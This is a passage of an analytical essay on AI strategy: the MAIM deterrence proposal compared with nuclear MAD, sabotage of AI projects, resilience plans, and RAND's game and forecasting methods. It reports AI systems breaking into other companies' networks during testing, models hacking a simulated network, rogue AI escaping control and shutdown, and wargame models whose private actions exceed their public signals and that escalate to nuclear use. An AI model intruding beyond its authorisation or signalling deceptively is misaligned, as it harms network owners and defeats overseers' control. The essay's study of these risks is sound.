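Arnold adds that the agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once, and that a breakthrough could come faster than they could confirm it. More spying would help, but it could also make matters worse, because a laboratory that catches a spy cannot easily tell whether the spy came to measure its progress or to steal its work.

A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. If China buys a large number of chips to offer cloud computing and American officials mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, they may sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. If they miss a real bid, they may not get another chance to stop it. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects and one of them is an attempt at recursion. A rival's intelligence service recognises the real one 90% of the time and wrongly flags each of the others 10% of the time. On average, it will raise 0.9 correct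 alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms will be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments have heard of MAIM. They think inspections and regular talks could reduce the danger. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that dropping the proposal would remove the problem. But MAIM requires better intelligence than MAD does, because a government that relies on it has to act on an estimate of a rival's progress. Under MAD, a government whose nuclear forces can survive an attack can wait for the first explosion before deciding anything.

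### Where is the line?

The other state also has to know what it must not do. David Abecassis examined this problem in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, so its criticism does not come from indifference to the danger. Abecassis drew up seven conditions for successful deterrence, partly from Mazarr's earlier work:

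1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can tell when somebody crosses it.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It has the means to carry out its threat.
5. It has the will to do so.
6. The threatened loss is greater than the likely gain.
7. The other state takes losses and gains into account.

He thinks the first three are the hardest for MAIM. Drawing the line at fully autonomous research leaves very little room for error, because the state might by then be only days or weeks from a decisive advantage. Drawing it earlier is difficult because AI abilities tend to advance together. A company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it a better AI researcher, even unintentionally. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training by giving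 it better tools.

Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, using Schelling's example of salami tactics. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

Inspections might solve much of this, and Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a project it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The state could threaten other targets instead, such as other industries, but that would look much more like blackmail.

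In response, Hendrycks and Khoja say that recursion is a usable red line because most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure without specifying how devastating, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If all else fails, a state can use a minor act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far.

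The power grid example also counts against MAIM, because the vague American threat that protects the grid could protect American data centres too, and so deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

### The line in 2026

The proposed red line is no longer hypothetical, because AI now does a good deal of AI research. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track this and estimated that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

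凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and sorted them into a hierarchy. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 4, AI does most of a task from general instructions and people supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none reached level 5.

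In August, Anthropic had therefore not crossed the line defined in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But the share led by AI had grown at least 26-fold in six months without any single event that would have prompted a rival to act. A company could also stay just short of the line indefinitely by keeping a few engineers to approve what the AI proposes. If research is already moving at machine speed, those engineers may matter little to a frightened government in Beijing, which would have to decide whether an AI-led share of 50% or 90% was too much.

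Governments might use figures like these to draw a better line. A measured share of AI-led work is more precise than a term like "superintelligence", and rivals could agree to report it. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check such numbers. For now, the estimate covers only one company, which published it voluntarily and used its own model to do the rating, so a foreign government would be unlikely to start or call off an attack because of it.

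MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. These are easier to monitor, and a state that crossed the line would still be far from superintelligence. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The drawback of an earlier line is that governments would have to give up many benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections introduced for MAIM could later support earlier lines.

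### Would sabotage stop a project?

A clear line does little to deter developers if crossing it only leads to a delay. MIRI points out that developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and that a cyberattack is unlikely to reach every machine before somebody notices. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the policy exercises that Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both projects continue at a slower pace. Nothing in these exercises suggests that sabotage would be decisive, though governments may not behave as the players do.

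Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident, because the most advanced models need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and they think powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. To protect itself, a state would have to spend time and money that it needs for the AI race.

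Recent tests support part of their case. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attempts by three OpenAI models to break into the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, in which it had not planted a way in. Two of the models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

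Skilled intrusion is evidently becoming cheap, which makes the lower steps of the ladder easier to take. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. An AI company at risk of sabotage would have defenders, who could use the same models to find weaknesses first. Breaking into a network is also much easier than setting back a research programme by a year.

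Because intrusion is easy, a state could also mistake an accident for sabotage. According to Biddle, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine testing. If that happened to a leading Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Beijing might well take it for American sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage can deter whoever is behind it. That may be true for a state deciding whether to race, but a state that has just lost a project needs to know who was responsible to decide whom to punish.

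Cutting off an AI system's electricity may be harder than it seems. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. They also found that American officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly, even to an escaped system in their own country. Rivals therefore have more reason to fear an uncontrolled AI, because they cannot assume that the government of the country where it is running could stop it.

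### What Iran and the Gulf attacks show

Iran is the main example for defenders of pre-emption. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its uranium enrichment plants. The attacks did serious damage and probably delayed the programme. But afterwards international inspectors, who had monitored the plants for years, lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the United States was at war with Iran again the following spring. Years of sabotage and threats had not persuaded Iran to give up enrichment, although they may have discouraged it from building a bomb.

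Iran's nuclear program was in most respects an easier target than a Chinese or American AI project would be. Its attackers were after a few known sites and a material that inspectors could weigh, and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The war in 2026 also showed that data centres are vulnerable to attack. Amazon said drones struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March and damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers lost services, and Amazon advised them to move their work to other regions. The strikes were not an attempt to stop superintelligence, and ordinary cloud services are easier to move than a training run that needs tens of thousands of connected chips. The attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that large data centres are hard to protect, but they took place in a war that had already begun, so they provide little evidence about whether a nuclear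 power would start a war over a rival's research.

### What a racing state has to lose

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the original paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) found a problem with the incentive to comply. A state that gives in to the threat has to stop its programme, while one that ignores it may have its programme destroyed. If these losses are about the same, the state might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

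The problem is easy to see in numbers. Let $G$ be the value of winning the race, $L$ the loss from no longer having a programme and $m$ the chance that sabotage works. Racing is worth $(1-m)G - mL$ and stopping is worth $-L$, so racing is better when

$$(1-m)(G+L) > 0.$$

Racing is better than stopping unless sabotage is certain to succeed. For example, if $G = 100$, $L = 10$ and sabotage has a 90% chance of success, racing is worth $10 - 9 = 1$ and stopping is worth $-10$.

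One solution is to threaten more than the loss of the programme. In this example, stopping would be the better choice if successful sabotage brought an extra loss of more than about 12. MIRI reaches the same conclusion by distinguishing denial from punishment. Sabotage that only interrupts a project is deterrence by denial, which tends to be fairly stable. If denial is too weak, the state making the threat must also threaten punishment, perhaps by attacking targets unrelated to AI, which raises the risk of a wider war.

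Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping all AI development, because it can push a state away from recursion and towards slower methods. Suppose the state would lose only 2 by giving up recursion alone. If sabotage works 90% of the time, racing is worth 1, which is still better than $-2$. At 95%, racing is worth $5 - 9.5 = -4.5$, so the state holds back. It would also hold back at 90% if its leaders came to believe that they might lose control of the result and so halved the value of winning to 50, because racing would then be worth $5 - 9 = -4$.

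A modest demand makes a threat of sabotage more likely to work, and so does convincing leaders that recursion endangers them. Even then, sabotage has to be very reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that races anyway will have to spend heavily on protection, which slows it down.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Reliable sabotage may require physical attacks, which are the hardest kind to threaten credibly. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* summarises the RAND commentators' argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that the most advanced projects depend on far fewer sites. This is probably true today, but a state that wanted to prevent a project from restarting elsewhere would have to hit many more.

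Even one missile strike on an American data centre could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 review of US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore accept the possibility of American dominance later rather than a serious risk of nuclear war now. De Gaulle similarly doubted that the United States would risk nuclear war to defend France.

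Threats on the lower steps of the ladder are more credible, because states already use cyberattacks on each other. They also resemble Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, since a cyberattack on a rival's most valuable project creates a danger that neither side fully controls. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which generally favours deterrence over racing, warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless. States would then have only missiles to threaten with, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

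Whether threats of sabotage could deter also depends on attitudes. Most governments regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion could change, but it would have to do so before the crisis.

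Oscar Delaney tried to combine these uncertainties in a later paper. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60% likely after that that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives

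$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25.$$

The figures are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Lowering each by ten points gives 15%, and raising each by ten points gives 39%. Still, one in four is a substantial chance, and the estimate comes from somebody who had helped write one of the main critiques.

### Would it encourage an early attack?

The RAND commentary's most serious objection to MAIM is that it would push both sides to act early. Nobody knows exactly when a rival's project becomes dangerous, and after that moment it may be too late to stop it. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, a situation the commentary called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that expected sabotage would also have a reason to hurry, since reaching superintelligence first might make it immune.

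Arnold describes how each side's fear of attack could increase the other's. If Chinese leaders think Washington is about to attack their project, they may attack American projects first, and Washington could reason the same way. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, but AI rivals have no equivalent of the submarines and silos that gave nuclear powers a reason to wait.

Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the AI race, not MAIM, for the risk of escalation. They argue that without agreed steps and inspections, rational states would escalate anyway. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it had no other way to stop its rivals. A recognised escalation ladder would let states start with a minor action and negotiate.

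Fear of a sudden, decisive lead would probably be dangerous under any policy. Whether mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) reduces the danger depends on which parts of it governments adopt. Inspections and talks about red lines would give both sides more time, and would be useful even to states that had renounced sabotage. A government can much more easily adopt plans to attack data centres on its own, but without inspections and talks, those plans would increase the fear.

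Mazarr finds that neither the United States nor China seems to be thinking in terms of MAIM so far. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay there. He reports that most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which slows China's progress but is not sabotage.

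### The case for surviving an attack

Mazarr thinks MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". MAD depended on forces that could survive a first strike, whereas MAIM would keep each side's most important projects open to attack and encourage the other side to prepare one. Wohlstetter had a similar concern about vulnerable bombers, which he wanted dispersed and sheltered.

Mazarr bases his alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, on a different forecast. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to be much more useful in some fields than in others. He also expects that discoveries will still have to be tested and factories built. If he is right, neither country will suddenly become all-powerful, and the likelier dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a disease or an AI system causing unintended harm.

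His strategy has four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would cooperate against dangers that both fear. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and on signs of misuse. It would keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and society harder to disable by dispersing and defending data centres, improving cybersecurity and preparing essential services to work through a disruption. It would also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

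*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, develops a related plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Nuclear planners used "riding out" an attack to mean absorbing it before responding. The paper calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against new weapons that a rival might build with AI. The plan is meant to avoid disaster however the AI race goes and to leave later leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that resilience can itself be a competitive advantage.

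This approach does not require anyone to recognise a critical moment or start a war over it. A country can also adopt much of it alone. The promise not to attack is its weakest part, as Mazarr concedes, because the two governments trust each other too little to rely on it.

### Does hardening look like a bid for dominance?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state buries or fortifies its AI projects while refusing inspections and ignoring warnings, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. Missile silos reassure an enemy because their owner does not need to fire quickly, but a fortified data centre alarms rivals, much as a national missile defence does, because it protects research that may produce the advantage they fear.

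The argument is strong for a secret, heavily defended project that is close to recursion, but much weaker for ordinary protection. Companies have to guard their models against criminals and terrorists as well as foreign governments, and after the drone attacks in the Gulf, rivals would have little reason to treat a reinforced roof as a hostile act. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can observe their projects and intervene. Weaker security would also make dangerous models easier to steal, and the non-proliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is meant to prevent such theft.

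Protecting hospitals, power grids and water supplies threatens nobody, so the two camps can agree on most of Mazarr's last point. They disagree mainly about whether to protect the AI projects themselves, and that depends on how fast AI will advance. If progress is gradual, rivals can tolerate each other's protected data centres. If one country can pull far ahead in a few months, resilience will not help the others much, and a well-protected project that escapes its owners' control will be harder for anyone to stop.

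### MAD and MAIM compared

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical comparison of the two situations, explains why speed matters so much. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability $\pi$ and wins a prize worth $V$. If it fails, the attacker suffers a loss $D$, and the attempt costs $I$ in either case. If waiting is safe and worth zero, attacking pays only when

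$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With $D = 100$ and $I = 5$, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 17. Against an enemy with well-protected forces, where the chance of success is only 10%, the prize would have to exceed 950.

The model assumes that the loser of a race to superintelligence gets nothing if the winner keeps control of the AI, and shares in the disaster if the winner does not. Waiting is then no longer safe, so a smaller prize is enough to justify acting early. At a 50% chance of success, the prize has to exceed 110 when waiting is worth zero, but only 10 when waiting is worth $-50$. Mazarr disputes the assumption that the winner takes everything. If he is right, waiting is much less harmful and the pressure to act early mostly disappears.

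| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What is threatened | The destruction of the attacker's society | The loss or delay of an AI project, with some risk of a wider war |
| When the threat is carried out | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| Visibility | Satellites and radar detect launches within minutes, with occasional false alarms | Large data centres are easy to find, but progress inside them is not |
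| Survivability | Stability requires forces that can survive an attack | Stability requires projects that remain open to attack |
| Effect of waiting | Fairly safe, because retaliation is still possible later | Dangerous if a rival could soon gain a decisive lead or lose control, much less so if progress is gradual |

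## Whether RAND's methods suit the study of AI strategy

The comparison between MAD and MAIM borrows ideas from the Cold War, and researchers on AI strategy have borrowed methods from it too. They build game-theory models, write scenarios, run political games, poll experts and, as in systems analysis, look for policies that hold up under many assumptions. Some of them work at RAND. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre pays for its research from donations and RAND's own income, whereas the Air Force paid for most of RAND's early nuclear work.

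### Modelling the race as a game

Rapoport used the prisoner's dilemma to criticise the nuclear arms race, and RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies it to the United States and China. Each country can develop AGI as fast as possible, for fear that the other will gain a decisive lead, or it can hold back. RAND explained in a December 2025 newsletter that the two countries could cooperate if both decided that the risks of going fast outweighed the benefits of being first.

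An invented example shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 4, racing together at 2 and being left behind at 1. Racing may also cause a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 10, and the risk is 1.5 times as high if both race as if only one does.

| Risk of disaster if one country races | Both hold back | Race alone | Left behind | Both race | Best choice |
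|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 15% | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Do the same as the other |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2.5 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is low. At 15%, each country will hold back if it can be sure the other is holding back too, which makes inspections very valuable. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a series of two-state games, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. These models help explain why sensible people disagree about the race, but a government cannot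 use them to determine whether the risk is 5% or 30%.

### Asking experts

RAND also developed the Delphi method for combining experts' guesses. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey worked on it from the early 1950s. Experts answer separately, learn something about one another's reasoning and then answer again. In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds and some corrections by the researchers, the range had narrowed to 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the estimates had become more accurate.

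Forecasts of advanced AI have a similar problem. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the researchers were asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants in a January panel gave widely varying dates for AGI, and that several saw the general shortening of forecasts as a reason to plan early. That is a reasonable use of the forecasts because it does not depend on any particular date.

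Scenarios need not include dates or probabilities. One RAND report explores eight possible outcomes of AGI development and how the results for the United States depend on whether control of the technology is centralised. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces papers that this University of Pennsylvania centre commissioned jointly with RAND. It considers whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself. Governments most need to know more about each other's progress if the main danger is uncertainty, but they need a way to slow down if it is the race.

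### RAND's political games in the 1950s

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes fierce disputes in the early 1950s between RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists over how to study the effect of nuclear weapons on war and politics. The mathematicians had tried a "cold war game" that reduced relations between states to a few quantities. The sociologists Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier thought this left out most of what mattered.

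In their own game, area specialists played the governments they knew best and could invent moves. Referees could reject a move that was beyond a government's power. They also played "nature", introducing events that no government controlled, such as the death of a leader. RAND ran four of these games in 1955 and 1956, and the last took several weeks and included State Department diplomats.

Goldhamer and Speier had hoped to test American strategies with political games, but they explained in a 1959 article that this would have taken far too many games, since a strategy that works once may have worked because of the other players. They also did not think the games could predict events. They valued the games mainly for teaching players how a crisis looks to another government, and for exposing questions that the specialists could not answer.

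### The day after AGI

RAND's current games are much shorter. Girven, who describes the programme, counts 52 two-hour sessions using nine crisis scenarios by October 2025. They totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency*, the players advise the president in turns as new information arrives.

The reports on these games are most useful as records of how the players reasoned. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. In *Infinite Potential—Insights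 on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, Sytsma (2026) lists the preparations that participants in 26 games about economic disruption thought necessary. The list shows what informed people worry about, but it doesn't show which preparations would work.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Language models can play far more games than people can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

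Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously. They chose from 30 actions that Payne adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not numbers. Once a model reached the nuclear rungs, its action had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally going one to three rungs higher, and its opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not.

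| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won against other models, deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched signals | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached limited nuclear use or a higher rung | 86% | 64% | 79% |

Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels of violence. At middle levels, which included nuclear threats and limited nuclear use, it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint, which its opponents exploited when there was no deadline. When a deadline made defeat certain, it escalated suddenly against opponents that had predicted restraint. Credible signals did not make the games stable. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other highly credible, and the game ended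 in seven turns.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the rung for limited nuclear use. Some of the higher rungs are only threats to destroy cities, so the figure may overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice from lower rungs.

Threats seldom worked. Models issued 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of all choices.

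Human players have often been more cautious. Schelling ran games about Berlin for American officials in 1961, and Kaplan recounts that the organisers had great trouble getting the players to start a war.

Payne's rules probably explain part of the difference. The side that chose the higher rung in a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game, so conceding usually lost territory. The instructions also encouraged escalation by telling the models in one scenario that allies would defect if the leader looked weak, and in another that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Deterrence theory assumes that nuclear war is far worse than giving in, but the scoring counted territory and military losses, not civilian deaths. Two games ended with a winning nuclear strike on the last turn. Running the same games with a heavy penalty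 for nuclear war would show how much of the aggression came from the rules rather than the models.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. He expected newer models to replace these three soon, and they have.

### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues used a simpler format in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026). They wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, then varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 multiple-choice questions. They asked each of eight American and Chinese models every question five times, with the options in random order.

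In the escalation scenarios, the Chinese model ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, did so most often, in 23%. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini had the highest rate of actual nuclear use, at only 1.9% of its answers, and also the highest rate of choosing not to escalate. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

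The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions. A researcher who asked each question once could easily mistake chance variation for a model's strategic personality. This is a reason to be cautious about the differences between models in Payne's 21 games.

The two studies look further apart than they are, because Payne's models had many chances to use a nuclear weapon. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

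$$1 - 0.981^{31} \approx 0.45.$$

Repetition alone could therefore produce nuclear use in nearly half the games. The rules, the rising tension within each game and the different versions of the models could account for the rest, but neither study separates these causes.

For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Human games are an imperfect comparison. The War on the Rocks article points out that players' backgrounds and moods are hard to control for, and that games encourage people to act when real leaders might wait.

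### Can a model trained on Schelling test Schelling?

Payne reports strong support for Schelling's ideas about commitment and for Kahn's ladder. But the models' training text very probably includes Schelling, Kahn and decades of commentary on them, so a model that writes about credibility and escalation dominance may be repeating what strategists say leaders do. The prompts also supplied some of the ideas. They mentioned escalation control and described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so it is not very surprising that models playing that leader wrote about using unpredictability as a tool.

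Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently after reading the same instructions, and that each played both leaders. This is good evidence that the instructions did not dictate how the models played. But models trained on the same texts could also play differently, so the differences do not make them independent sources of evidence.

The simulations are more useful for finding mistakes in an argument than for confirming it. If a crisis plan is meant to calm both sides but a range of models keeps escalating under it, planners have reason to look for a flaw in the plan. They could then repeat the most interesting games with people, as Goldhamer and Speier might have done if they had been able to run hundreds of games. An earlier study that Payne cites compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models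 significantly more aggressive. Such results would have to become much rarer before models could stand in for officials.

### Why the Cold War template is useful

Nobody had fought a war between nuclear powers when Wohlstetter's team studied bomber bases, and waiting for data would have meant waiting for such a war. The work still produced the idea of second-strike survivability, which governments adopted. Payne makes the same defence of theorising before the evidence exists.

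This precedent supports some kinds of AI research more than others. Wohlstetter's team could measure distances, fuel loads and the blast that a shelter could withstand, and its main recommendation made sense under many different guesses about what Soviet leaders wanted. In parts of AI strategy, analysts can likewise find out how long a company would need to replace a destroyed data centre, how few factories make the most advanced chips, and whether hospitals could keep working if their AI services failed. Frelinger and Mueller's proposals for resilience build on questions like these. It is much harder to measure how fast AI will improve or what a government would do with superintelligence.

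### Where it misleads

Numbers about AI can look as reliable as the ones about shelters. In the table of payoffs above, the best choice at a risk of 5% is the opposite of the best choice at 30%, and a government could not find out by experiment which figure is right. Such calculations are worth doing if they show which assumption matters, but a recommendation that depends on a single value of the risk deserves little trust.

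The standard models also have two players, each acting as a single rational state. The Federation of American Scientists' panel agreed that American strategy must take China into account, but warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race. A Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only a Dutch company can supply, so other governments have influence over both competitors. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would be another participant, with no equivalent in nuclear theory.

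Assuming the worst about a rival is also riskier in AI strategy than it was in nuclear strategy. Wohlstetter overestimated the danger of a Soviet attack, but his main remedy, protecting American bombers, threatened nobody. A government that wrongly believes its rival is close to superintelligence may speed up its own research or sabotage the rival's, and either would give the rival good reason to do the same.

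The most important difference may be that private companies develop the leading AI systems. Governments owned nuclear weapons and decided how many to build, whereas AI companies mostly decide what to train and when to release it. RAND's *Stability* recognises competition between laboratories as well as between states. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which some teams play governments and others play companies. Its developers found that the companies usually raced, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Governments in the game that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader. A model with only two states would leave out a company that cuts its safety tests short to beat a domestic competitor.

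### RAND's proposal for 2026

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (March 2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues proposed a starting point that does not depend on who wins the race. They argue that humanity needs two interdependent things to benefit from AI: people must be able to live alongside AI systems while keeping real control over their own lives, and competing countries must have security arrangements stable enough to give them time to build such a society.

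Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the proposal at Fudan University, stresses the importance it places on keeping future choices open. Yuan was most struck by the proposal's claim that neither the United States nor China wants to lose the ability to decide its own future.

This covers dangers that a two-player race leaves out, such as people gradually losing control to systems that no enemy built. Rivals can also discuss it without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive. But it is much harder to calculate than the survival of a bomber force. Wohlstetter could estimate how many aircraft would survive an attack, but there is no agreed way to measure how much control people still have.
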